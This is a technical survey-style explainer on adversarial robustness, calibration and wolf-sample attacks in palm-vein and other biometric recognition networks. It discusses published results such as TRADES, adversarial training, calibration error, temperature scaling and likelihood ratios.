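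Suppose there are 10,000 independent weak features, each with a mean of +0.03 for one class and −0.03 for the other, and a standard deviation of 1. The sign of one feature identifies the class about 51% of the time. Averaging all of them reduces the standard deviation to 0.01, which puts the mean three standard deviations from zero, so the sign of the average is right 99.9% of the time. Ordinary training will therefore rely on the weak features.

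An attacker who can change each feature by up to 0.06 can shift the average of the weak features from +0.03 to −0.03. This cuts the accuracy of a classifier that relies on them from 99.9% to 0.1%. The same change barely affects the strong feature, which is either +1 or −1, so a classifier that uses only that feature scores 95% with or without the attack.

A more sophisticated rule doesn't help, because it must still favor either the strong feature or the weak ones when they disagree. On clean data they disagree in about 5% of cases, and the weak features are nearly always right. Under attack they disagree in about 95% of cases, and the strong feature is right. The classifier receives the same kind of input in both situations, so it can't apply a different rule to each. Each percentage point of clean accuracy above 95% therefore lowers robust accuracy by 19 points.

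| Share of disagreements in which the classifier follows the weak features | Clean accuracy | Highest possible robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 95% |
| One-fifth | 96% | 76% |
| Four-fifths | 99% | 19% |
| All | 100% | 0% |

More training data would not remove the conflict here, because it lies in the data itself. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) cites work by Ilyas and colleagues that traces the problem in real images to the same kind of feature, one that is useful for prediction but easy to disturb with a small change. This example does not show whether palm images depend on such features as heavily as it does.

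### Splitting robust error in two

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, start from a simple sum. If a model fails on an image under attack, either it was wrong about that image already, or it was right but a permitted change can alter its answer:

robust error = natural error + boundary error.

For ResNet18 trained with MixUp on TJU600, natural error is 6.1% and boundary error is at least 89.0%. With label smoothing, the figures are 5.1% and at least 24.5%. The two networks differ almost entirely in boundary error, which clean accuracy does not measure.

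This sum doesn't imply a trade-off, since both parts could be zero. But the paper gives an example in which accuracy and robustness conflict. Points lie on a line from 0 to 1, divided into strips of width ε that alternate between two classes. A perfect classifier makes no natural errors, but every point lies within ε of the other class, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that gives the same answer everywhere is wrong half of the time, but no attack can change its answer, so its robust error is also 50%, the lowest possible.

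The researchers turned the sum into a training method called TRADES, which minimises the average of

*L*(*f*(*x*), *y*) + (1/λ) · max over δ of *L*(*f*(*x*), *f*(*x* + δ)).

Here *f*(*x*) is the network's full set of probabilities. The left-hand term penalises wrong answers on clean images, and the right-hand term penalises any change in the output that an attacker can cause. A larger 1/λ gives the right-hand term more weight. The table shows the effect on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, under 20-step PGD with a budget of about 8 brightness levels.

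| 1/λ | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 0.2 | 89.6% | 37.7% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 3 | 83.8% | 49.7% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

As 1/λ rises in TRADES, each further gain in robustness requires a larger loss of clean accuracy. Raising 1/λ from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers clean accuracy by less than two points and adds 11 points under attack, while raising it from 3 to 5 lowers clean accuracy by about two points and adds only one under attack. The tradeoff also depends heavily on the data. On MNIST, raising 1/λ from 0.1 to 5 added 4.6 points under attack and lowered clean accuracy by only a quarter of a point. TRADES remains a standard baseline. *SORA* (2026), a paper on faster adversarial training, compares against it with 1/λ set to 6.

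### Are real images far enough apart?

In both examples, the classes overlap or touch. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues checked whether classes of real images do too in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020). They defined the distance between two images as the largest difference at any one pixel, and looked for the closest pair of images from different classes. If that distance is more than 2ε, an attacker who can change each pixel by at most ε can't turn images from two classes into the same image.

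| Dataset | Usual ε | 2ε | Closest training images from different classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.180 |

The last two rows leave out a handful of duplicates and very noisy images.

When the classes are more than 2ε apart, there is a classifier that is both accurate and robust to changes of up to ε. It assigns every image to the nearest class. Changing a clean image by up to ε leaves it within ε of its own class and more than ε from every other, so the classifier's answer stays the same.

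The same argument works for palm veins at the attack budget in *AGVBench*. That budget is 0.2 brightness levels, so images of different people need to differ by only just over 0.4 levels at some pixel. Any two different 8-bit images differ by at least one level at some pixel. Resizing could shrink that difference, but two people's palms will normally differ by far more than one level somewhere. So robust classification of those images was almost certainly possible, even though the benchmark's networks failed under attack.

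This argument is weaker than it looks. A single bright speck can also put two images of the same palm far apart by this measure. The ideal classifier also depends on every image that each palm could produce, and the proof doesn't show how to learn these from a few examples. In the artificial dataset of Tsipras and colleagues, the noise has no upper limit, so the classes overlap and no such classifier exists.

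Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues conclude from their experiments that the trade-off comes from current training methods and isn't inherent, which seems the best reading for the datasets discussed here, CIFAR-10 and SVHN. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network resisted the PGD attack on about 93% of its training images but on only 44% of new ones. Adding dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, narrowed such gaps. In TRADES training on SVHN, dropout raised clean accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1% and accuracy under PGD from 54.4% to 62.4%. An ordinary network with dropout still had higher clean accuracy, at 96.7%. Even if the trade-off isn't inherent, anyone training a network now still faces it.

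### Learning from five images per palm

A dataset large enough to train an accurate classifier can be far too small to train a robust one. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved this in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* for two classes of points scattered around opposite centres. With the amount of scatter they chose, a single example is enough to learn a classifier with 99% clean accuracy. To learn a robust classifier, any algorithm needs a number of examples that grows roughly in proportion to ε²√*n*, where ε is the most an attacker can change each pixel and *n* is the number of pixels.

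For a 224 × 224 image, √*n* is 224. A vein network may not need 224 times as many images, because the proof doesn't specify the constants, but this factor makes the size of vein datasets a concern. In *AGVBench*, the VERA220 dataset has five training images per palm, or 1,100 in all. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 per class, yet a network that Schmidt and colleagues trained on it had a robust accuracy of 47% on new images, about 50 points lower than on the training images.

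MNIST is easier because its pixels are almost all black or white. Rounding each pixel to black or white removes most small perturbations, and the researchers proved that this kind of rounding can eliminate the need for extra data when features have only two values. Vein images are mostly mid-grey, so they are unlikely to benefit in the same way.

The number of images alone can't explain the vein results, because ResNet18 was far more robust on SCUT1100, with five training images per palm, than on TJU600, with ten.

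Unlabelled images can supply some of the missing data. Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, split robust error into a part that depends on the correct labels and a part that depends only on whether the model's prediction stays the same under attack. Training can reduce the second part without labels, so a vein recognition company could use captures with no name attached, though these would still be biometric data.

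More training data doesn't always reduce the clean accuracy lost to adversarial training. *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2020) proved for two simple kinds of data that the gap in clean error between adversarially trained and ordinary models can widen as data are added, before it shrinks. In experiments by Tsipras and colleagues, adversarial training sometimes improved clean accuracy when there were few training images, especially on MNIST, because it worked like data augmentation, but it reduced clean accuracy when there were more.

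So adversarial training might reduce a vein network's accuracy less than we would expect from the results on photographs, and it might even improve it. *AGVBench* doesn't include adversarial training among its 30 methods, so it is an obvious one to add.

### Adversarial training, step by step

Adversarial training, in its usual form, repeats the following steps:

1. Take a batch of training images with their correct identities.
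2. Add a small random change to each image, within the budget ε.
3. Run PGD against the network's current weights, often for about ten steps, to make the loss as large as possible.
4. Compute the loss on the attacked images, still using the correct identities.
5. Adjust the weights to reduce that loss, then move on to the next batch.

Adversarial training has to rerun the attack for every batch because changing the weights changes which perturbations do the most damage. Ten PGD steps add ten forward and ten backward passes through the network. Zhang, Xing and colleagues estimate that this typically takes more than ten times as much computation as ordinary training, although they point to later methods that avoid most of the extra computation.

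TRADES changes the third step so that PGD searches for the largest difference between the outputs for the clean and altered images. The random start is then essential, because the difference and its gradient are both zero at the clean image, and PGD cannot move from there without a nonzero gradient.

The same procedure could train a verifier that compares embeddings. With the triplet loss, PGD would alter the anchor image to move its embedding away from the right person's and towards the wrong person's, and training would then reduce the resulting loss.

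Adversarial training protects best against the kind of attack used in training. Kilany and Mahfouz call it the most popular defence for face verification but note that other kinds of attack can still succeed. *CAAP* found that adversarial training only partly reduced the success of adversarial patches against palmprint systems.

### What it costs in clean accuracy

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained models from RobustBench with ordinary ones. Where a published result existed for the same architecture, the adversarially trained models had lower clean accuracy by an average of 7.9 points on CIFAR-10, 8.5 on ImageNet and 14.0 on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes to CIFAR-10's ten. The perturbation budget for the ImageNet models was half that for the CIFAR models.

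The loss of clean accuracy that comes with robustness has shrunk over time. Robust ImageNet models published in 2019 had an average clean accuracy of 62.6%, and those from 2024 had 77.4%. On CIFAR-10, the early network of Mądry and colleagues scored 87.3% on clean images and 45.8% under twenty-step PGD. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's comparison, from 2024, scored 93.6% on clean images and 75.3% under the stronger AutoAttack with the same perturbation budget. Researchers have improved both measures, though the best ordinary models reach 99.5% on clean images.

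One robust ImageNet model scored 0.39 points higher than its ordinary counterpart, but the ordinary model used an older training recipe, so this isn't strong evidence that robustness can come without a loss of accuracy. The comparison also uses published baselines instead of retraining each model, and it includes no robust models newer than 2024.

Recent work has thus clarified the loss of accuracy that comes with robustness, but it has not settled the theoretical dispute. In October 2026, *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* still described the trade-off as hard to handle. The remedies it lists include giving more weight to misclassified examples, adding unlabelled data and changing how the training labels represent the classes.

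### MixUp as a possible exception

On TJU600, MixUp made ResNet18 easier to fool, even with the single-step FGSM attack. MixUp had seemed to offer robustness without lower accuracy, because Zhang, Deng and colleagues proved that, for logistic regression, the loss under a small attack is at most roughly the MixUp loss.

The theorem's guarantee is weak partly because the MixUp loss can't get close to zero. When an image blends two classes, its label is mixed too, so even the best possible output leaves some loss. If all mixing proportions are equally likely, the lowest possible average loss for such blends is 0.5. With two equally common classes, only half of all blends mix the classes, so the overall minimum is 0.25. A misclassified image has a loss of at least ln 2, or about 0.69, so an average loss of 0.25 under attack is compatible with errors on up to 36% of images.

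With 600 palms, nearly every blend combines two different palms. If the theorem extended to that case, the minimum loss would be about 0.5, which would allow errors on up to 72% of images. This calculation is rough because the theorem concerns approximations of both losses, but a network could still satisfy the bound and be easy to fool.

Zhang, Deng and colleagues suggested combining MixUp with adversarial training to resist multi-step attacks such as PGD. That would be worth trying on vein recognition, where MixUp improves clean accuracy enough to offset a considerable loss from adversarial training.

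### Evidence from faces and eyes

*Adversarial Attack Challenge for Secure Face Recognition 2025* (Tremoço, Medvedev et al., 2025) describes a competition at that year's International Joint Conference on Biometrics (IJCB). Teams received ordinary face images and versions altered by ten kinds of attack. The organisers tested the teams' systems on a private set with 11,000 genuine pairs, 100,000 impostor pairs, 44,000 evasion attempts and 220,000 impersonation attempts. Three of the four attack methods in the test were new to the teams. The organisers generated the attacks without access to the teams' systems, using a public face network for attacks that needed gradients.

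The table compares three entries from the resilience track, in which teams' systems had to keep recognising faces under an attack called SI-FGSM. This form of FGSM combines gradients from several scaled copies of an image so that the attack transfers better to other networks.

| Entry | Defence | Equal error rate, clean | Evasion success | Impersonation success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team-Roma | Blurring the image | 4.1% | 14.0% | 6.1% |
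| Gradient Ascent-0 | Restoring the image with a second network | 12.9% | 20.8% | 10.9% |
| SaeidUCC | Adversarial training with PGD | 39.2% | 41.3% | 47.1% |

The adversarially trained entry did worst in every column, but its 39.2% error rate doesn't show how much adversarial training reduces accuracy, because the teams used different networks. Team-Roma, which included Bunzel, started from one already trained on a large face dataset. Measuring the reduction would require training the same network on the same data with and without attacked images.

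Another attack covered the face with a grid of black lines. It raised Team-Roma's equal error rate from 4.1% to 24.2%, but SaeidUCC's only from 39.2% to 42.8%. SaeidUCC had little accuracy to lose, like the classifier that gives the same answer for every input. Robustness figures are therefore hard to interpret without the clean error rate.

Blurring worked well against SI-FGSM but did little against an attack that corrupts the most significant bits of the pixel values. That attack succeeded in 82% of evasion attempts. As in the tests of MsMemoryGAN, the attacker didn't know about the defence.

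In the detection track, teams had to distinguish attacked images from clean ones. The winning entry, from BioLab, missed 0.19% of attacked images and wrongly flagged 3.5% of clean ones. Team-Roma missed 8.7% but flagged only 0.43%. Detection leaves the recognition network unchanged, but a terminal that rejected every image flagged by the winning detector would turn away about one in 29 attempts by genuine users.

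Tremoço and colleagues found evasion generally easier than impersonation. Mahmoudifar (2026), in *Security Evaluation of CNN-based Authentication System under Adversarial Attack*, found the reverse. FGSM and PGD attacks on a pretrained face verifier, using its own gradients, succeeded more often with impostor pairs than with genuine ones. Access to the weights or the choice of threshold may explain the difference, but a vein system's designer shouldn't assume that impersonation will be the harder attack. Mahmoudifar also tried simple defences that need no retraining, and found that JPEG compression and median filtering gave only partial protection. JPEG compression gave the best overall balance, while median filtering, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood, preserved clean accuracy slightly better.

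*ABRobOcular* extends this kind of testing to recognition from the eye region. It covers five white-box attacks, including FGSM and PGD, with nine defences, and four black-box attacks with four defences. On average, the white-box attacks succeeded against eye-based verification about 40% to 50% of the time. Monocle Blending, one of the black-box attacks, succeeded 45% to 99.6% of the time.

The most effective defence, Strip Augmentation, reduced the success of attacks that cover part of the eye by between 75% and 97%, and of white-box attacks by up to 92%. If the 92% is a relative reduction, an attack that had worked half the time would work 4% of the time. Whether a bank should adopt the defence also depends on how many genuine users the system then rejects and how well it withstands an adaptive attack.

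## Calibration: whether a model's confidence can be believed

A palm or vein recognition network usually gives a confidence with each answer, which is the probability it assigns to the identity it picked. Software can use this number to decide whether to open a door, ask for a card as well, or call a guard. A network is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct.

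Clean accuracy records only whether the identity a model rates most probable is correct, so it doesn't measure calibration. Two networks can give the same answer for every image, and so have the same accuracy, even if one is 99% confident and the other is 50% confident.

### Expected calibration error

The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). The tester sorts *n* predictions into *M* bins by confidence, for example ten bins of equal width, and computes

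ECE = Σₘ (|*B*ₘ| / *n*) · |acc(*B*ₘ) − conf(*B*ₘ)|.

Here |*B*ₘ| is the number of predictions in bin *m*, acc(*B*ₘ) is the share of them that are right, and conf(*B*ₘ) is their average confidence.

Suppose a network makes 100 predictions, each with a confidence of 0.64, and 95 of them are right. All of them fall into the bin from 0.6 to 0.7, where accuracy is 0.95 and average confidence is 0.64. The ECE is the difference, 0.31, and the network is underconfident. If only 33 predictions had been right, the ECE would also have been 0.31, but the network would have been overconfident.

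Errors in opposite directions don't cancel in the ECE. If half of the predictions have 90% confidence and are right 70% of the time, and the other half have 60% confidence and are right 80% of the time, the ECE is 20 points, even though average confidence and average accuracy are both 75%.

A low ECE doesn't mean the confidence is informative. A network that gave every answer a confidence of 0.95 and was right 95% of the time would have an ECE of zero, but nobody could use its confidence to pick out the mistakes.

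### Calibration of the vein networks

*AGVBench* reports ECE for its three palm-vein datasets. The table shows ResNet18's results, in percentage points.

| Training method | VERA220 | TJU600 | SCUT1100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 4.10 | 7.96 | 3.66 |
| AutoAugment | 1.91 | 10.00 | 3.11 |
| Cutout | 12.71 | 0.94 | 1.13 |
| CutMix | 21.20 | 24.99 | 13.91 |
| MixUp | 31.26 | 33.77 | 8.93 |
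| PuzzleMix | 29.65 | 31.13 | 26.45 |
| Label smoothing | 38.42 | 47.88 | 26.18 |

MixUp makes ResNet18 far more accurate on VERA220 but also raises its ECE more than sevenfold. Label smoothing gives a higher ECE than MixUp on all three datasets. Methods that alter one image at a time usually harm calibration much less, though which of them gives the best calibration varies by dataset.

### Most of the error is underconfidence

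The researchers write that many of the mixing methods are overconfident. For the most accurate ones, this can't be the main problem.

Split the ECE into *O*, the part from bins where confidence exceeds accuracy, and *U*, the part from bins where accuracy exceeds confidence:

ECE = *O* + *U*.

Confidence can't exceed 1, so the gap in an overconfident bin is at most 1 − acc(*B*ₘ), the share of wrong answers in that bin. Adding up the overconfident bins, *O* can't exceed the share of wrong answers in the whole test, which is 1 − accuracy. It follows that

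*U* ≥ ECE − (1 − accuracy).

ResNet18 trained with MixUp is wrong on 4.73% of VERA220 images, so overconfidence can account for at most 4.73 of its 31.26 points of calibration error. At least 26.5 points come from underconfidence. With label smoothing on TJU600, overconfidence can account for at most 5.12 of 47.88 points, so at least 42.7 come from underconfidence.

The same reasoning limits the average confidence, because average accuracy minus average confidence equals *U* − *O*. For MixUp on VERA220, average confidence is between 64.0% and 73.5%. For label smoothing on TJU600, it is between 47.0% and 57.3%, although the network is right about 95% of the time.

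The published accuracies are medians over the last ten passes through the training data, so the ECE may come from slightly different weights. That could hardly change the conclusion, because accuracy would have to be below 69% for overconfidence alone to produce MixUp's ECE on VERA220.

The researchers' remark could still be right about some of the less accurate networks. With SaliencyMix on VERA220, ResNet18 is wrong on 16.64% of images and has an ECE of 16.53 points, so overconfidence could in principle explain all of the calibration error. On SCUT1100, however, ResNet18 has an accuracy of at least 97.7% and an ECE of at least 8.9 points with each of the ten mixing methods, so most of the calibration error must be underconfidence in every case.

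### Why photographs gave the opposite result

Earlier experiments suggested that MixUp and label smoothing could fix bad calibration. *On Mixup Training* (2019) compared them with ordinary training on several datasets of everyday images. Both methods generally reduced overconfidence and improved calibration, and MixUp usually did best.

Later work was less favourable to MixUp. *Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation can Harm your Calibration* (2020) found that MixUp's mixed labels lower a network's confidence, and that combining several networks' predictions lowers it further. Its remedy, CAMixup, applies MixUp only to classes on which the network tends to be overconfident. *A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) also cites evidence that MixUp does not necessarily improve calibration.

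These findings are consistent if MixUp and label smoothing mainly lower confidence, which helps a network that is far too confident and harms one whose confidence is about right. Without augmentation, ResNet18 has an ECE of only 4.10 points on VERA220, so there is little overconfidence to remove. ViT-S starts with a much larger error on TJU600, 16.78 points, which CutMix reduces to 8.87 and GridMix to 2.79. MixUp still overshoots and raises the error to 26.56.

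The training targets account for only part of the shift. Label smoothing sets a target confidence of 0.90. If ResNet18 gave every TJU600 test image that confidence, its ECE would be about 5 points instead of 48.

The large number of palms may explain much of the rest. If all 599 wrong palms get the same score, that target corresponds to the lead of 8.6 calculated earlier. If the lead shrinks to 6.3 on a new image, each wrong palm is still very improbable, but together they account for more than half of the probability, and confidence falls to 0.48. A network trained without smoothing can have a much larger lead, and if that lead shrank by the same amount, from 15 to 12.7, confidence would stay above 0.99. This calculation is simplified, but it suggests that results from photograph datasets with ten or a hundred classes are a poor guide to a system with hundreds of users.

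MixUp has a similar effect. When all mixing proportions are equally likely, the larger of the two label weights in a blend averages 0.75, so the network rarely trains on an image whose target is full confidence in one class.

### What happens at a confidence cut-off

Suppose a door opens only when the network's confidence is at least 90%. With MixUp on VERA220, average confidence is at most 73.5%, so the door would stay shut for at least 18% of the test images, although the network misidentifies fewer than 5%. With label smoothing on TJU600, it would stay shut for at least 36%.

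Underconfidence of this kind mostly harms genuine users, whom the system rejects after identifying them correctly. Overconfidence lets wrong answers through. An operator who sees many false rejections may lower the cut-off, but without new measurements nobody knows how many impostors the lower cut-off admits.

Poor calibration isn't a problem if the operator sets the threshold from measured error rates and doesn't treat the score as a probability. At a false match rate of 1 in 10,000 on VERA220, ResNet18's true accept rate is 92.27% with MixUp and 51.00% without augmentation, so by that measure the MixUp network is far more useful despite its poor calibration.

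Label smoothing can also make a confidence cut-off worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, and ECE doesn't detect this. A cut-off works best when wrong answers have lower confidence than right ones, whatever the actual values are. Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, tested this on ImageNet by training networks that differed only in the amount of smoothing. They then rejected the least confident answers until no more than 1% of the remaining answers were wrong. For every network trained with smoothing, this meant rejecting nearly all the answers.

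They argue that smoothing lowers the top score more when an answer is likely to be right than when it is likely to be wrong, so mistakes move up the ranking. Normalising the scores after training largely undid the damage. Xia and colleagues also stress that a network can be well calibrated and still rank its mistakes badly, or the reverse. The vein benchmark doesn't report how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, which a designer who plans to use a confidence cut-off would need to know as well as the ECE.

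### Repairing the confidence without changing the answers

Temperature scaling is the simplest repair for bad calibration. It divides all of a network's scores by the same positive number *T* before they become probabilities:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*a*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*a*ⱼ/*T*).

Suppose the scores are 4 for Ann, 2 for Ben and 1 for Cleo.

| *T* | Ann | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 98.0% | 1.8% | 0.2% |
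| 1 | 84.4% | 11.4% | 4.2% |
| 2 | 62.9% | 23.1% | 14.0% |

A temperature below 1 raises the confidence and one above 1 lowers it, but Ann still ranks first. The developer chooses the value of *T* that makes the correct answers most probable on images kept out of training. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found that modern networks were more accurate than older ones but worse calibrated, and that temperature scaling was surprisingly often the most effective remedy.

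For the smoothed network in the simplified example above, a temperature of about 0.67 would raise a confidence of 0.48 to 0.95. Much of the large ECE in the vein results might therefore be easy to remove. But finding the temperature takes spare images, and the benchmark uses all ten of VERA220's images per palm, five for training and five for testing.

*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) compares networks before and after temperature scaling, because a general tendency towards high or low confidence can hide other differences between them. The vein benchmark's ECE figures appear to be for unscaled outputs, and scaling could change how the methods rank. Scaling might not favour MixUp, because *Tailoring Mixup to Data for Calibration* (2023) cites work in which MixUp's calibration got worse after scaling.

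Chidambaram and Ge (2023), in *On the Limitations of Temperature Scaling for Distributions with Overlaps*, proved that temperature scaling works less well as classes overlap more, meaning that the same input could belong to more than one class. With many classes, its performance in their setting approaches that of random guessing. They also proved that a modified form of MixUp training can give reasonably good calibration in such cases. Clear palm images from different people probably overlap very little, so this result may matter more for blurred or badly cropped ones.

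### Good calibration is no defence

Temperature scaling can't change how easy a network is to fool, because it preserves the order of the scores for every image an attacker could make. True robust accuracy stays the same even if the ECE falls from 48 points to 2.

The benchmark's results also show that good calibration does not imply robustness. For ResNet18 on TJU600, label smoothing has the highest ECE of any training method but also the highest accuracy under PGD, 70.37%. Cutout has the lowest ECE, 0.94 points, but its accuracy under PGD is 16.05%, about half that of the network trained without augmentation. On SCUT1100, FVRASNet without augmentation has a clean accuracy of 92.96% and an ECE of 1.95 points, but PGD reduces its accuracy to 0.14%. An operator who checked only clean accuracy and calibration would have no reason to suspect this weakness.

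Label smoothing and MixUp are both badly calibrated, but MixUp is among the easiest methods to attack, so label smoothing's high score doesn't mean that bad calibration protects a network. Calibration and robustness are also separate in language models that state their confidence in words. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) found that one method designed to improve calibration did so, but was also more vulnerable to attack.

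However, extreme confidence can mask gradients and make an attack look weaker than it is, as in the earlier example of scores multiplied by 1,000. Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* with a text classifier trained on film reviews. An attack that changes individual characters reduced its accuracy from 89.0% to 20.1%. They then used a very low temperature to raise the classifier's average confidence to almost 100%. The same attack now reduced accuracy only to 65.6%, although the classifier's answer to every possible text was unchanged.

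Raina and colleagues let the attacker recalibrate a copy of the classifier, search for damaging texts on that copy, and use them on the original. The original's accuracy fell to 21.6%. They recommend temperature scaling in every robustness test to rule out this kind of masking.

The vein networks' confidence is much less extreme. For example, ResNet18's average confidence on TJU600 without augmentation is between 77.5% and 93.6%. Still, fitting a temperature to each network before attacking it would be an easy way to check the benchmark's comparisons, especially those involving label smoothing.

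### When the attacker aims at the confidence

An attacker can also corrupt the confidence and leave the predicted identity alone. Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024), in *Calibration Attacks*, studied four ways of doing this:

- An underconfidence attack reduces the gap between the predicted class and its closest rival.
- An overconfidence attack pushes the probability of the predicted class towards 1.
- A maximum miscalibration attack lowers the confidence of right answers and raises that of wrong ones.
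- A random confidence attack pushes each confidence towards a randomly chosen value.

The query-based version of the attack adapts Square Attack to keep a change only if it moves the confidence in the wanted direction and leaves the predicted class the same. Accuracy under this attack is therefore identical to clean accuracy.

The table shows results for a ResNet-50 with 88.1% accuracy on CIFAR-100.

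| Attack | ECE | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.2 | 91.6% |
| Underconfidence | 54.0 | 46.5% |
| Overconfidence | 12.4 | 99.6% |
| Maximum miscalibration | 60.6 | 50.2% |
| Random confidence | 55.8 | 51.4% |

The overconfidence attack raises the ECE least because an accurate network, as with the vein networks, can be only slightly overconfident. The underconfidence attack needed a median of only 43 queries per image. The maximum miscalibration attack raised the ECE from 1.9 to 41.9 points on a network for German traffic signs with 97.2% accuracy.

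These attacks are also harder to detect than ordinary ones. On CIFAR-100, one detector's accuracy was 82.9% for the ordinary Square Attack but only 54.3% for the underconfidence version, little better than chance. Obadinma and colleagues tested a wide range of defences, including two of their own, and concluded that serious limitations remain.

Such an attack can be enough to get past a palm terminal that requires a minimum confidence. Suppose an attacker's best match is Ann, with a confidence of 0.4, and the terminal requires 0.9. He only has to raise the confidence, because the model already identifies him as Ann. A test that counted only changes of identity would not record this as a successful attack. An underconfidence attack could instead lock Ann out or send her to a manual check.

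Research on this problem now extends beyond images. *The Confidence Trap* (2026) designs attacks of this kind for graph neural networks, which classify items by their connections to other items. The difficulty is altering the graph enough to shift the model's confidence without changing the predicted label.

A tester can also compute ECE on attacked images. The benchmark doesn't do this, but its other results suggest that a network could be very overconfident under attack. Under PGD, ResNet18 trained with MixUp is right on only 4.87% of TJU600 images, so even an average confidence of 40% would be about 35 points too high. On clean images the same network is badly underconfident. A single temperature can't correct both errors, because it would have to raise confidence on clean images and lower it on attacked ones.

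Fillioux, Christodoulidis and colleagues (2026), in *CalCErt*, try to limit in advance how bad calibration can get. For each confidence bin *k*, and for any change to the image with a total length of at most *R*, their bound is

|accuracy − confidence| ≤ clean gap + sampling error + *L*ₖ*R*.

The clean gap is the one measured on ordinary images, and the sampling error accounts for the limited number of test images. *L*ₖ estimates how steeply confidence can change with the image, using the largest gradient found in the bin. The bound covers only images whose confidence is far enough from the bin's edges to stay inside it.

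Fillioux and colleagues tested the method on 11 sets of medical images with several attacks, using *R* = 0.1. When the test images resembled those used to compute the bound, it held for 90% to 99% of the bins. Two simpler methods, based on calibration measured on altered images, gave bounds that held for less than half. Fillioux and colleagues describe the work as a first step. It doesn't yet give a strict guarantee, because the gradient at an image shows only how fast confidence starts to change, and the slope may be steeper a little farther away. The radius is also small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing every pixel of a 224 × 224 grey image by a fifth of a brightness level gives a change of length about 0.18, which is already larger than *R*.

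### What calibration is good for in biometrics

Calibration matters most when someone has to combine a confidence score with other information. Suppose a palm network identifies a customer as Ann with a confidence of 0.64, and a face network identifies the same customer as Ben with a confidence of 0.80. Software that uses the identification with the higher confidence will choose Ben. But if the palm network is right 95% of the time at 0.64 and the face network is right 80% of the time at 0.80, Ann is the better choice.

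For verification, a more useful number than the classifier's probability is the likelihood ratio:

LR = probability of this score if both images show the same person / probability of this score if they show different people.

A classifier's probability depends on who else is enrolled and is calculated on the assumption that the correct person is enrolled, whereas a likelihood ratio (LR) concerns a single comparison. A common way to obtain an LR is to fit log LR = *a* + *b* · *s* to the similarity scores *s* of known genuine and impostor pairs. As long as *b* is positive, this keeps the scores in the same order, so the equal error rate and the true accept rate at a fixed false match rate don't change.

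If two traits provide independent evidence, their likelihood ratios (LRs) multiply. A palmprint with an LR of 200 and a vein pattern with an LR of 50 together give 10,000. Palmprints and veins from the same hand aren't fully independent, since a badly placed hand can spoil both images, so multiplying their LRs may overstate the evidence.

Likelihood ratios also help an operator set a threshold from the costs of the two errors. The rule with the lowest expected cost is to accept if

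LR > (cost of a false acceptance / cost of a false rejection) × (share of impostors / share of genuine users).

If a false acceptance is 100 times as harmful as a false rejection and one attempt in 1,000 comes from an impostor, the likelihood-ratio threshold for acceptance is about 0.1. If impostors make one attempt in ten, it rises to about 11. A badly calibrated likelihood ratio would put the threshold in the wrong place even if the operator knew exactly how harmful each error was.

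Forensic examiners use the likelihood ratio to describe the strength of a match without deciding who is guilty. A court can combine it with the other evidence:

odds after the comparison = odds before × LR.

Suppose the other evidence puts the odds that a suspect left a palmprint at 1 to 10,000. If a well-calibrated system reports a likelihood ratio of 1,000, the odds rise to 1 to 10, a probability of about 9%. If a badly calibrated system reported 1,000,000 for the same comparison, the odds would rise to 100 to 1, a probability of about 99%. The two systems might still rank every pair of prints identically and have the same error rates.

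To measure this kind of calibration, forensic researchers use the log-likelihood-ratio cost:

*C* = ½ [ average of log₂(1 + 1/LR) over genuine pairs + average of log₂(1 + LR) over impostor pairs ].

A system that always reports an LR of 1 provides no evidence and has a cost of 1. Confident mistakes raise the cost sharply. For example, an LR of 1/1,000 for a genuine pair adds about 10 to the sum in the first average. The cost depends on both how well the scores separate the two groups and how well the ratios are calibrated.

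Like an ordinary false match rate, a likelihood ratio based only on zero-effort impostors doesn't account for deliberate attacks. When an attacker can alter the image of one trait, multiplying the two traits' likelihood ratios can make this problem worse, because a huge false ratio from the attacked trait can outweigh valid evidence from the other.

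## Single inputs that match many people

The attacks described so far start from one person's image and try to make a system misread it. An attacker can instead look for a wolf sample, a single input that a matcher accepts as many different people. This attack requires no image of the victim.

The term "wolf" comes from speaker recognition, where it meant a person whom systems easily mistook for other people. *Wolf Attack Probability* (Une, Otsuka and Imai, 2007) widened the term to cover any input, including fakes and synthetic images.

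### The average and the maximum

For any input *s*, let *a*(*s*) be the share of other people's templates that it matches at the chosen threshold. The false match rate and the wolf attack probability (WAP) summarise this quantity differently:

FMR = average of *a*(*s*) over ordinary people's inputs

WAP = maximum of *a*(*s*) over all possible inputs

Suppose one input in 10,000 matches every template and the rest match none. The FMR is only 0.01%, but the WAP is 1 because an attacker who finds that input can pass as anybody. If the input is a printed pattern rather than a real hand, ordinary tests never include it, and the measured FMR is zero.

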